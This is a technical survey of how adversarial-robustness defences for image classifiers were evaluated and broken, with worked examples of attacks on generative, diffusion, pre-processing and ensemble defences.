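The error-correcting codes had one step that spoiled the gradient, and the attack worked once the evaluators removed it. A generative classifier from 2018 was harder to analyse. It combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Standard attacks failed, and no single component was obviously the cause. Tramèr and colleagues broke it after working out which of the four terms separated one class from another.

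The defence comes from *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018). A generative classifier estimates how probable the image is given each class, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each class is given the image, which an ordinary classifier estimates directly. If adversarial examples lie far from the natural images of every class, a good model of natural images should give adversarial examples low scores. That would make the classifier harder to fool and the attack easier to detect.

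### How the classifier scores an image

The most robust version, GBZ, assumes that a hidden list of numbers η, called a latent vector, gives rise to both the image $x$ and its label $y$:

$$p(x,y,\eta)=p(\eta)\,p(y\mid\eta)\,p(x\mid\eta).$$

Scoring a class exactly would mean adding this up over every possible η, so the defence samples instead. For each candidate class $k$, it does the following:

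1. An encoder takes the image and the class $k$, and returns the mean μ and spread σ of a normal distribution.
2. The defence draws ten latent vectors from that distribution.
3. One decoder turns each vector into a reconstructed image $x^*$, and another turns it into label scores $y^*$.
4. Each vector receives the score

$$s=-\|x-x^*\|_2^2-\mathrm{CE}(y^*,k)+\log\mathcal N(\eta;0,I)-\log\mathcal N(\eta;\mu,\sigma).$$

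5. The ten scores combine into the logit $l_k=\log\big(\tfrac1{10}\sum_i e^{s_i}\big)$.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second, a cross-entropy, penalises label scores that don't favour $k$. The third is the log prior, which measures how plausible the latent vector is without regard to the image. The fourth corrects for the encoder's choice of where to sample by giving less weight to each vector that the encoder is more likely to propose. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

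This worked for handwritten digits (MNIST) but not for CIFAR-10, where two related designs classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues therefore used the generative classifier to model extracted features Φ(x) instead of the pixels. The feature extractor Φ is fixed and is the ninth convolutional layer of an ordinary pre-trained VGG16 network.

The best of their detectors uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

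$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

Here $q$ is the classifier's output for the image, and $p$ is its average output on training images of the class it predicts. The detector rejects the image if the divergence exceeds a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean training images. Suppose there are two classes and the average output is (0.98, 0.02). An output of (0.97, 0.03) has a divergence of 0.002, one of (0.60, 0.40) has 0.42, and one of (0.9999, 0.0001) has 0.09. The detector can therefore catch attacks that produce overconfident outputs as well as those that barely change the predicted class.

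### What the original evaluation found

On MNIST with ε = 0.3, PGD reduced GBZ's accuracy to 32.5%, and the KL detector detected about 92% of the successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy to 38.3% at ε = 0.02 and 24.2% at ε = 0.05. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely because white-box attacks did better than both attacks through substitute networks and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the logits. On a sample of MNIST images, accuracy was 79.0% under SPSA and 29.7% under PGD. But GBZ draws new latent vectors for every query, and this kind of noise can weaken a gradient-free attack more than a white-box one, as Parametric Noise Injection had shown.

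In the paper's own evaluation, the momentum iterative method, which is PGD with a running average of past gradients, left only 5.6% accuracy on MNIST, 27 points less than PGD at the same budget. Such a large gap between two similar attacks suggests that PGD had not converged. Averaging gradients over steps probably cancelled some of the sampling noise.

They also attacked the classifier and detector together by adding a detection penalty with weight λ to the classifier's loss. The results below are for GBZ on MNIST with ε = 0.2, against a detector that rejects images whose logit for the predicted class is unusually low. The last column follows from the other two.

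| Weight λ on evading the detector | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images that fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

A similar attack on the KL detector, with λ = 0.1, fooled both the classifier and the detector on about 5% of images. Li and colleagues took the trade-off as evidence that an attacker could not defeat both at once, but one would expect the same trade-off from an attack that adds the two losses together. They did not claim robustness to every attack. Their appendix warned that someone might move an image perceptually close to the wrong class, as measured by the distance between a network's internal features. An attack of almost exactly this kind later broke the CIFAR-10 version.

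### Random noise as an attack

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that even attacks with very large perturbation budgets, ε = 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10, had not reduced accuracy to zero. They began by guessing that the four terms probably did not matter equally, so attacking one of them might be enough. They also guessed that once an attack fooled the classifier, a small adjustment to the logits might fool the detector too.

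Neither running PGD for longer nor drawing more latent vectors helped much. The next attack, adding random noise to the image, should be one of the weakest available, but a few thousand independent trials reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%.

The noise in the image had little effect. The scores varied so much between sets of latent vectors that the model misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the model made a mistake. With a 5% error rate, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one mistake. The defender can fix this by drawing more latent vectors, but every classification then takes more computation.

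That error rate probably doesn't apply to every image. Li and colleagues reported 97.45% clean accuracy for GBZ on MNIST, which would be impossible if every image failed at least 5% of the time. At that rate, a few thousand attempts per image would also have defeated nearly all of them, not just over half. Some images were probably close to being misclassified and failed often, while others almost never did.

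An adversarial example that works once may have succeeded by chance. The evaluators wanted examples that would work repeatedly, so they needed to know what determined the scores.

### Comparing the terms between classes

They compared each term for the true class with the same term for the other classes. Only the label cross-entropy differed much. They don't give the values, so this table uses invented scores for an image of a 3, with 8 as the closest rival.

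| Term | Class 3 (true) | Class 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | −41.0 | −41.3 | 0.3 |
| Label cross-entropy | −0.1 | −7.6 | 7.5 |
| Log prior | −88.2 | −88.0 | −0.2 |
| Correction for sampling | 61.5 | 61.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | −67.8 | −75.5 | 7.7 |

Only the differences between the classes' scores affect the answer, and the label term supplies 7.5 of the 7.7 points by which class 3 wins. An attacker who chose a term by its size would ignore the label term, which is only −0.1 for the true class, and target the prior or the correction for sampling. If a perturbation makes the reconstruction worse by 20 points for both classes, the totals drop to −87.8 and −95.5, and the answer is still 3. If the perturbation instead raises the label cross-entropy for class 3 from 0.1 to 8.0 and changes nothing else, the total for class 3 drops to −75.7 and the answer becomes 8.

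GBZ's design is a likely reason for this pattern. Neither decoder receives the candidate class. The class enters the score only through the encoder and the label cross-entropy, so if the encoder proposes similar latent vectors for every class, the other three terms will also be similar across classes. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes a related weakness, identified by Fetaya and colleagues in 2020, in which a model that learns only to make its training images probable may make little use of the class. If that happened here, the decisions came mostly from the label decoder, an ordinary discriminative network that takes the latent vector as input. Tramèr and colleagues did not remove the other three terms to test this.

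The large terms could still cause wrong answers. The defence draws separate latent vectors for each class, so the random errors in those terms don't cancel when the classes are compared. If the true class led by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the wrong class would win about 9% of the time. The same noise would enter the gradient of any attack on the full score.

The new attack used PGD only to raise the label cross-entropy for the true class. It drew 100 latent vectors instead of ten to reduce the noise, which is effectively EOT. The evaluators then tested the resulting images on the original defence with its ten vectors. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the images still fooled the defence when it drew new vectors.

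Although the attack ignored the KL detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. For MNIST, this was the more important result, since the momentum attack had already reduced the accuracy of the classifier alone to 5.6%. The low detection rate seems to be due mostly to the choice of term, and probably not to averaging over latent vectors. When Li and colleagues accounted for the sampling in their own attack, the KL detector still caught 91.4% of the successful examples, although they used a smaller budget and ten vectors.

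### Matching the features of another image

The evaluators next tried to lower the KL divergence directly, but the attack failed. Each step took a lot of computation because it needed the scores for all ten classes. The detector's statistic is also an awkward target because it compares the output with the average for the predicted class, so the comparison changes abruptly when the prediction does.

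A feature adversary avoids the problem. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a barely visible change to one image can make a network's internal representation mimic that of a different natural image. The attacker picks a clean target image $x_t$ from another class and a layer $f_l$, and solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|f_l(x')-f_l(x_t)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

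The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues turned the altered representations back into pictures, which resembled the target image.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) had already used feature adversaries to test a defence, a classifier that compares an input's internal representations with those of training images. For each image, the attack targets the image from another class that is closest to it at the first layer, which presumably makes the match easier. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents an implementation of the attack in CleverHans, the library that Li and colleagues used for their own attacks.

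Tramèr and colleagues first matched the output of the label decoder to its output for a clean image of another class. On CIFAR-10 this fooled the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time. They then saw that they could do something simpler. The rest of the CIFAR-10 defence sees the image only through Φ, so they matched the VGG features themselves:

$$L(x')=\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

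This attack succeeded every time. If the match were perfect, the encoder, the decoders, the four terms and the detector would all behave as they do for the clean target, whatever latent vectors the defence drew. In practice the match only has to be close enough. The loss has no randomness and no weight λ, and minimising it requires no gradient through the generative classifier.

The final attack therefore did not use the term comparison, which had been used to break the classifier and show how weak the detector was. For CIFAR-10, the decisive part was the extractor, an undefended network that Li and colleagues had added to make the classifier accurate. Feature matching would probably be harder with an adversarially trained extractor, because small perturbations change such a network's representations much less.

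### The 90% ceiling on MNIST

The MNIST version has no separate extractor, and each adversarial example fooled it on about 90% of the model's random draws. The attack's failures on the other 10% could have come from real resistance, or from the same randomness that made the model misclassify clean images up to 10% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same mean and spread always gave the same latent vectors. This did not change the model's accuracy. They then ran PGD on the label cross-entropy and stopped as soon as the current image was misclassified and got past the detector. The attack succeeded on every image.

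Stopping early works here because the result is repeatable. With fresh draws, the attack might stop at an image that got past the detector by luck and would fail on the next try. The test shows that the classifier and detector don't stop the attack once the randomness is removed, so randomness is the likely cause of the ceiling. It doesn't show that the original defence has adversarial examples that work nearly every time, since an image that fits one fixed set of draws may fail on others. Tramèr and colleagues leave that question open. The result for the defence as published is therefore 90%, because the 100% was measured on a modified version.

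### Newer generative classifiers

Most recent generative classifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. If the network also receives a class label, it should predict the noise best when the label is right. With $x_t$ for the image at noise level $t$, $n$ for the added noise and $w_t$ for a weight, the score for class $k$ is

$$l_k=-\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\big[w_t\,\|n_\theta(x_t,t,k)-n\|_2^2\big].$$

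*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds a step, likelihood maximisation, before this classifier. This step changes the image by up to 8/255 to make it more likely under the diffusion model. The paper tests each part, and some older generative classifiers, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
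|---|---|---|
| SBGC, a score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% |
| JEM, an energy-based generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Likelihood maximisation with a separate WideResNet | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| Likelihood maximisation with the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% |

Removing likelihood maximisation lowers robustness by 39.7 points, while replacing the diffusion classifier with a WideResNet lowers it by 4.0. Likelihood maximisation, which runs before the classifier, therefore appears to matter far more than the classifier does, but it is also the hardest part to attack. The diffusion classifier allows exact gradients, but likelihood maximisation itself uses gradients, so an exact attack on it needs second derivatives. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to compute these for only one of the five steps in the full defence.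 For the rest, they used BPDA with the identity.

They argue that BPDA is good enough because, in the one-step version, it left 69.92% accuracy and exact gradients left 69.53%, a difference of two images. This is fair evidence for one step, but errors in the approximation could build up over five. They also found that the gradients hardly changed when they repeated the calculation, which shows that the gradients are consistent but not that they are correct. However, using one random noise level per step, instead of averaging over all of them, reduced the computation the defence needed and made it much more robust. An evaluator should be suspicious when extra noise improves robustness, so 75.67% is best treated as an upper bound. A longer attack would need a lot of computation, as *ADBM* (2024) puts the computation needed to run this defence at several hundred times that of its own purifier.

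The diffusion score is also a sum, with one term for each noise level. Chen and colleagues found that dropping many of the levels had little effect on clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. The terms that determine the answer on clean images are therefore not always the ones that matter under attack, and an evaluator should compare terms on both clean and attacked images.

Certificates give firmer evidence than attacks, but for smaller changes. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) certifies over 70% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. This is close to the 76.95% accuracy that the plain diffusion classifier kept under attacks of that size in the earlier tests, although the two figures describe different versions of the classifier. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about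 1.74, far outside the certified range.

A related design uses a diffusion model only as a source of features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses diffusion features and synthetic images to improve adversarial training. Using both increased robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, measured mainly with AutoAttack.

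Other generative classifiers have been tested mainly with general-purpose attacks. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) joins a feature extractor to a generative classifier, much as Li and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, and evaluates it with PGD. The natural next test would be an attack that matches the extractor's features. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) uses three standard attacks, Square, Pixle and APGD. Li and colleagues' defence had also withstood standard attacks, so such results are weak evidence of robustness.

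The classifier by Chen, Inouye and Gao would be interesting to decompose in the same way. It converts an image into 680 discrete tokens at increasingly fine scales and adds up the log-probability of each scale under each class. The first five scales contain only 55 tokens, but on a 100-class version of ImageNet they pick the ten most likely classes about as well as the full score. An attacker might start with those scales. The conversion to tokens would make the attack harder, because it has no useful derivative and a barely visible change to the image can alter 69% of the tokens. An evaluation that relied on plain gradients could therefore make the classifier look robust even if it wasn't.

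## Whether the pre-processing or the trained classifier gives the robustness

A defence that pre-processes its input usually also trains a classifier on the processed images, so any robustness could come from either part. The pre-processing is normally the new idea, and its designers credit it with the robustness. Attacks on four such defences, published between 2018 and 2024, suggest that the pre-processing contributed little and that training was the more likely source of any robustness that survived.

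### A Fourier step that was differentiable all along

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) presents a defence against ℓ0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. The defence uses the discrete cosine transform, which, like the Fourier transform, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. In most natural images, a small number $k$ of these patterns contain nearly all the content, which is why JPEG compression works.

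If an attacker alters at most $t$ pixels, the defence receives $y=x+e$, where $x$ is the clean image and $e$ is zero except at those pixels. It estimates the two in turn:

$$\hat x^{(i+1)}=H_k\big(F(y-e^{(i)})\big),\qquad e^{(i+1)}=H_t\big(y-F^{-1}\hat x^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $F$ is the transform, and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The first formula subtracts the suspected damage and estimates the image from what is left. The second marks the $t$ pixels that differ most from that estimate. After several rounds, the recovered image goes to a classifier trained on images compressed to $k$ coefficients.

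Bafna and colleagues proved that the recovered picture is close to the compressed original, but the proof does not cover the classifier's answer. They acknowledged that adversarial examples might exist within the proven distance, but thought it unclear how anyone would find one, "as our defense is non-differentiable". In one experiment, an attack on 30 pixels cut accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction restored it to 83.1%. However, they tested only attacks that took no account of the correction.

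The defence reportedly kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 altered pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because earlier research had found that altering 25 pixels is enough to change which digit a person sees. They also found that every step of the procedure was differentiable, since $F$ is linear and $H_k$ passes on the gradients of the entries it keeps and blocks the others. They only had to rewrite the procedure in software that computes gradients automatically.

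They then ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack on the transform and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended network, so the defence added no measurable robustness.

$H_k$ is the same function as the k-winners-take-all activation, which did stop ordinary gradient attacks. The results probably differ because a k-winners-take-all network applies it in every layer, while the Fourier defence applies it only before an ordinary network. In the Fourier defence, the entries that switch on or off are the weakest wave patterns kept, so each switch should change the picture only slightly.

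A differentiable step can still mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in networks with a fully differentiable front end and no component like JPEG compression. Evaluators therefore have to check both that the gradient exists and that it is useful for an attack.

### Mixup inference

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blend the input $x$ with clean images $s_k$ and average the classifier's outputs over the blends:

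$$\tilde x_k=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)s_k.$$

With λ = 0.6, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. In the stronger version, the added images come from classes other than the predicted one. The classifier was also trained on blended images, a method called mixup, so that it responds to a blend roughly in proportion to how much of each image the blend contains.

Their own results let us compare the two parts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under 200-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attacker ignores the pre-processing and targets only the classifier. Interpolated adversarial training combines adversarial training with mixup.

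| Training | Bare classifier | With Gaussian noise | With mixup inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reported | not reported | 6.1% |
| Mixup | 3.1% | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial | not reported | not reported | 55.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 42.5% | 53.5% | 63.3% |

With the same pre-processing, changing the training raises accuracy from 6.1% to 63.3%. Adding mixup inference to the best classifier raises accuracy by 20.8 points. But Gaussian noise adds 11 points in the same test, because almost any disturbance spoils some perturbations that an attacker has fitted to unprocessed images.

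Under Pang and colleagues' own adaptive attack, the defence was roughly 14.5 points more accurate than the bare classifier. When Tramèr and colleagues took gradients through the blending, the gain fell to 1.4 points, with the defence at 43.9% accuracy. They stopped at 50 PGD steps of 1/255 because the attack was slow, so more steps might remove the remaining gain. They blended in new images at every step and did not need EOT, probably because the defence itself averages over 15 blends in each pass. The defence also lowers clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%.

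Pang and colleagues' theory suggests why shrinking the perturbation helped so little. In their idealised linear model, blending with other classes weakens the perturbation, but it also lowers the true class's score, which the perturbation has to overcome, from 1 to 0.6.

### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tries to destroy the perturbation and then restore the image. The defence sets randomly chosen pixels to zero and fills them in by matrix estimation, a family of methods that recover a table of numbers from incomplete entries when the table has a simple overall structure. Yang and colleagues found that for 90% of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five components capture at least 90% of the image's energy.

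One version uses universal singular value thresholding (USVT). It writes the masked image as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weak ones:

$$N=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \hat M=\sum_{i:\,\sigma_i>\tau}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

$N$ is the masked image, $\hat M$ the reconstruction, $\sigma_i$ the strength of each pattern and $\tau$ a threshold. A slower version, nuclear-norm minimisation, searches for the simplest image that agrees with the unmasked pixels. The classifier is trained on each image under ten different masks, and at test time the defence draws a single new mask.

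ME-Net's original evaluation included attacks through other networks, gradient-free attacks, BPDA with 1,000 steps and two custom attacks. One custom attack perturbed the reconstructed image, and the other restricted the perturbation to the picture's main structures. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defence partly because this evaluation was thorough. They wanted to know why attacks that had broken similar defences had failed against it.

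All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues used nuclear-norm minimisation in their models, and Tramèr and colleagues used USVT in theirs.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Main structures only (Yang and colleagues) | 64.9% | 74.7% |
| Reconstructed image (Yang and colleagues) | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| BPDA, 1,000 steps (Yang and colleagues) | 40.8% | 52.8% |
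| BPDA, 200 steps (Tramèr and colleagues) | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT, 40 masks per step (Tramèr and colleagues) | 15% | 32% |

Both custom attacks were weaker than plain BPDA, so neither was a good test of the defence. The original evaluation dealt with the missing gradient but not the randomness. It repeated attacks from several starting points, but each restart still used noisy gradients. Averaging over 40 masks lowered accuracy by 20 points on the standard model and 18 on the adversarially trained one. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a standard model with nuclear-norm reconstruction to 13%, so the choice of reconstruction mattered little.

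Gao and colleagues found that an attack on random cropping and resizing does not need to average over several random draws at each step if it takes many steps with one draw each. Their argument assumes that each step is small compared with the budget. Yang and colleagues took steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so eight steps in the wrong direction could move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. A pixel's final value then depends mostly on the latest masks, however many steps came before.

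### What was left of ME-Net's robustness

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know why the standard model still kept 15%. One cause was the randomness, since an unlucky mask sometimes made the model misclassify an image it usually got right. They then checked whether the pre-processing returned something close to its input, as BPDA with the identity assumes. For CIFAR-10 it did not, because USVT filled in almost nothing and returned roughly the masked image.

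Masking has an exact derivative, which is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one, so the attacker needs to approximate only the derivative of USVT. Tramèr and colleagues tried this more accurate attack, but it worked slightly worse than treating both steps as the identity.

They don't explain why, but noise is a plausible reason. Suppose the mask drops half the pixels. With the exact derivative, each pixel gets a gradient from only about 20 of the 40 masks. With the identity, it gets one from all 40, including those that set the pixel to zero. The extra gradients are less accurate, but they may still point in the right direction often enough to make the average less noisy. Against BaRT, however, exact gradients worked much better than stand-ins, so evaluators need to try both.

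Tramèr and colleagues' most informative check was to attack the classifier without any pre-processing. They could not get its accuracy below 10%. One would expect it to fall to zero, because its designers had trained the classifier in the standard way, with no adversarial examples. The classifier's gradients also looked like recognisable features of objects, as those of adversarially trained networks often do.

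Training on masked and reconstructed images therefore probably made the classifier slightly robust. Under the attacks Tramèr and colleagues tried, the full defence kept 15% accuracy and the classifier alone kept at least 10%, so pre-processing at test time accounts for about 5 points of the 40.8% that Yang and colleagues reported. The 15% and 10% figures are upper bounds, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could break the classifier completely.

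Yang and colleagues were therefore partly right that masking helps a network learn more robust features. Most of the masks' benefit seems to have come from their use during training.

### When the attack used in training is too weak

The adversarially trained ME-Net keeps 32% accuracy under attack, less than the same architecture keeps with adversarial training alone, although the original evaluation had put ME-Net ahead by 52.8% to 45.0%. ME-Net probably does worse because the attack used in its training was weak, as with thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all.

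A few PGD steps are usually enough to adversarially train an ordinary network, but if a component hides or randomises the gradient, the same number of steps produces much weaker perturbations.

ME-Net trains its classifier on adversarial examples made with seven PGD steps and BPDA, drawing one new mask at each step. Suppose that a single mask gives the right direction for a pixel two times out of three, and that each step is 2/255. After seven steps, the pixel has moved the right way about 4.7 times and the wrong way about 2.3 times, for a net gain of less than 5/255, even before clipping at the edge of the budget. An attack that averages over many masks could move the same pixel the full 8/255, so in this example the network trains against little more than half the budget it will face.

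Training might also favour weights that make the approximate gradient a worse guide for the attack, since these lower the training loss just as robustness does. Tramèr and colleagues did not test for this. Adversarial training with the weak attack still raised ME-Net's accuracy from 15% to 32%.

The remedy is to train against the attack that breaks the defence, but this takes a lot of computation. Training against a seven-step attack with 40 masks per step takes 281 forward and backward passes per batch, including the one that updates the weights, instead of eight. Nuclear-norm minimisation takes about a second per image, and Tramèr and colleagues estimate that ordinary adversarial training with it would take around ten years on one processor. For most such defences, nobody knows how well pre-processing and adversarial training would work together if the training were adequate.

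### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a more recent defence that combined noisy pre-processing with a new way of pooling predictions. The paper reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The highest scores on RobustBench at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%, both from adversarially trained models.

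The defence makes copies of a 32-by-32 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour, enlarges the copies back to full size and stacks them into one 12-channel input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the small, constant movements of the eye. They fine-tune a pre-trained network on these stacks and add a small linear classifier to each of its layers. They had noticed that an attack on the final layer hardly affects the predictions from earlier ones.

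A pooling rule called CrossMax combines the layers' logits:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that no layer dominates.
2. Subtract each class's highest value across the layers, so that no class dominates.
3. Score each class by its $k$-th highest value. The released code uses the third highest.

Suppose three layers give logits for cat and dog of (5, 2), (4, 2) and (0, 12), because an attacker has fooled the third. A simple mean gives 3 for cat and 5.3 for dog, so the answer is dog. The first subtraction gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−12, 0), and the second changes nothing. With $k$ = 2, cat scores 0 and dog scores −2, so the answer is cat.

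CrossMax also gives the attacker less information. In this example, the gradient comes only from the second layer, and the first contributes nothing, even though it still favours cat too. If the attack changes the order of the layers, the gradient comes from a different layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted this as a strength and described a "cat-and-mouse-like setup".

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the network with multi-resolution inputs kept 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pooling its layers raised this to 53.12%, and pooling three such models raised it to 71.88%, so the pre-processing seems to supply more than half of the robustness.

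To check for gradient masking, they removed parts of CrossMax from a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06% when they replaced its last step with a mean, and they argued that masking would have caused a more drastic drop. This test is weak because the random pre-processing stayed in place and could have masked the gradient in every version. All the scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a sample of only 64 images.

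They also pointed out that attacks on the model produce recognisable pictures. For example, an attack aimed at the class "apple" turns a plain grey image into a picture of an apple. They took this as support for their hypothesis that models with interpretable attacks are also robust.

### Replacing CrossMax with a mean

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with the released code and found clear signs of gradient masking. The loss surface they plotted around an image was full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made it much smoother but left a substantial local minimum. In the binarization test, the original attack found the planted example in only 60% of cases, below the 95% needed to pass.

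They removed the obstacles one at a time. First they ran PGD for 500 steps. Next they replaced CrossMax with a mean, attacked this surrogate, and tested the resulting adversarial images on the real defence. Then they added EOT. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein described a similar transfer attack at about the same time in a public comment on the defence. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on 100 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

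| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version with a mean, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |

Replacing CrossMax had the largest effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, and EOT lowered it by another 5.1. The randomness may still have been more than a minor obstacle, because 500 steps with new draws had already averaged out some of it.

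Some examples fooled the surrogate but not the real defence. Zhang and colleagues guessed that these were close to fooling the real defence too, so they ran a few more PGD steps on each, this time with CrossMax in place. The gradient was still poor, but the examples needed little further change. They repeated this stage several times and reported final accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

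### An attack that exceeded its budget

Those last two figures were wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports finding a bug in the attack's code after trying to reproduce the attack. Each round of PGD stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but every later round started from the previous round's output. A pixel with a clean value of 60 could reach 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 after the default 20 rounds. Fort measured a largest change of 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four.

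The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Comparing each finished image with the original would have revealed it. The first rows of the table are probably sound, because they need only one round of PGD.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and published a new version of the paper under a different title. The corrected attack reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. The defence was therefore less fragile than the first version had suggested, but most of its reported robustness still came from the weakness of the attack used to measure it.

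Fort's reply reports, in the defence's favour, that a stronger model, which pools all 54 layers of a ResNet152, kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited adaptive attacks. Fort calls this figure preliminary and doesn't specify how many steps or images the test used. It is also less than half of the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count, because they change what people see. Shown two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from, a lecture audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, but the concern is legitimate, and Bartoldson and colleagues share it. However, they estimate that people would still score about 90%, so this effect is far too small to explain an accuracy of 11%.

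The recognisable pictures were also poor evidence of robustness. Many robust models have interpretable gradients, but this model had them too and was hardly robust. The gradients of ME-Net's classifier are therefore weak evidence that it is robust, and the failure of direct attacks on it is better evidence.

An ordinary network keeps 0% accuracy at this budget, so part of the defence may be giving a little real protection. Training on noisy, low-resolution copies is a plausible source, since training on masked images seems to have helped ME-Net. To test this, an evaluator could attack the multi-resolution network alone, with a single output and fixed random draws, and then check the results with new draws.

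Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 with adversarial training added. They trained on a single-step attack, even weaker than the one used for ME-Net. Zhang and colleagues could not test these models because they were not released. The ME-Net results are good reason to doubt the gain from adversarial training here.

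## Detectors and ensembles in which only some checks matter

CrossMax combined the outputs of many layers into one answer. Other defences let several classifiers vote, or add detectors that can reject an image after a classifier has labelled it. Each added part seems to make the attacker's task harder, but an attacker does not always have to beat every part. Evaluators can find out by writing down exactly when a wrong answer gets through. Suppose a classifier $f$ comes with checks $c_1,\dots,c_m$, and each check rejects an image whose score exceeds a threshold. An adversarial example $x'$ then has to satisfy

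$$f(x')\neq y,\qquad c_j(x')\le\tau_j\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,m,\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The attacker only has to meet these conditions. A more confident wrong answer, or a score far below its threshold, doesn't help and may use up budget that would have helped with another condition. Several evaluations went wrong because the attack optimised for an irrelevant condition or went far beyond what a relevant one required.

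### Noise sensitivity and excess confidence

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on the observation that random noise partly undoes an adversarial perturbation. If PGD has made a classifier label a cat as a dog, adding noise tends to raise the cat's logit relative to the dog's, even if "dog" still wins. For an image labelled $y$, the detector measures how much noise $\delta$ changes the gap between $y$ and each other class $i$:

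$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]-\big[z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big],$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits. It standardises this number for each pair of classes, and rejects the image if any of them exceeds its threshold.

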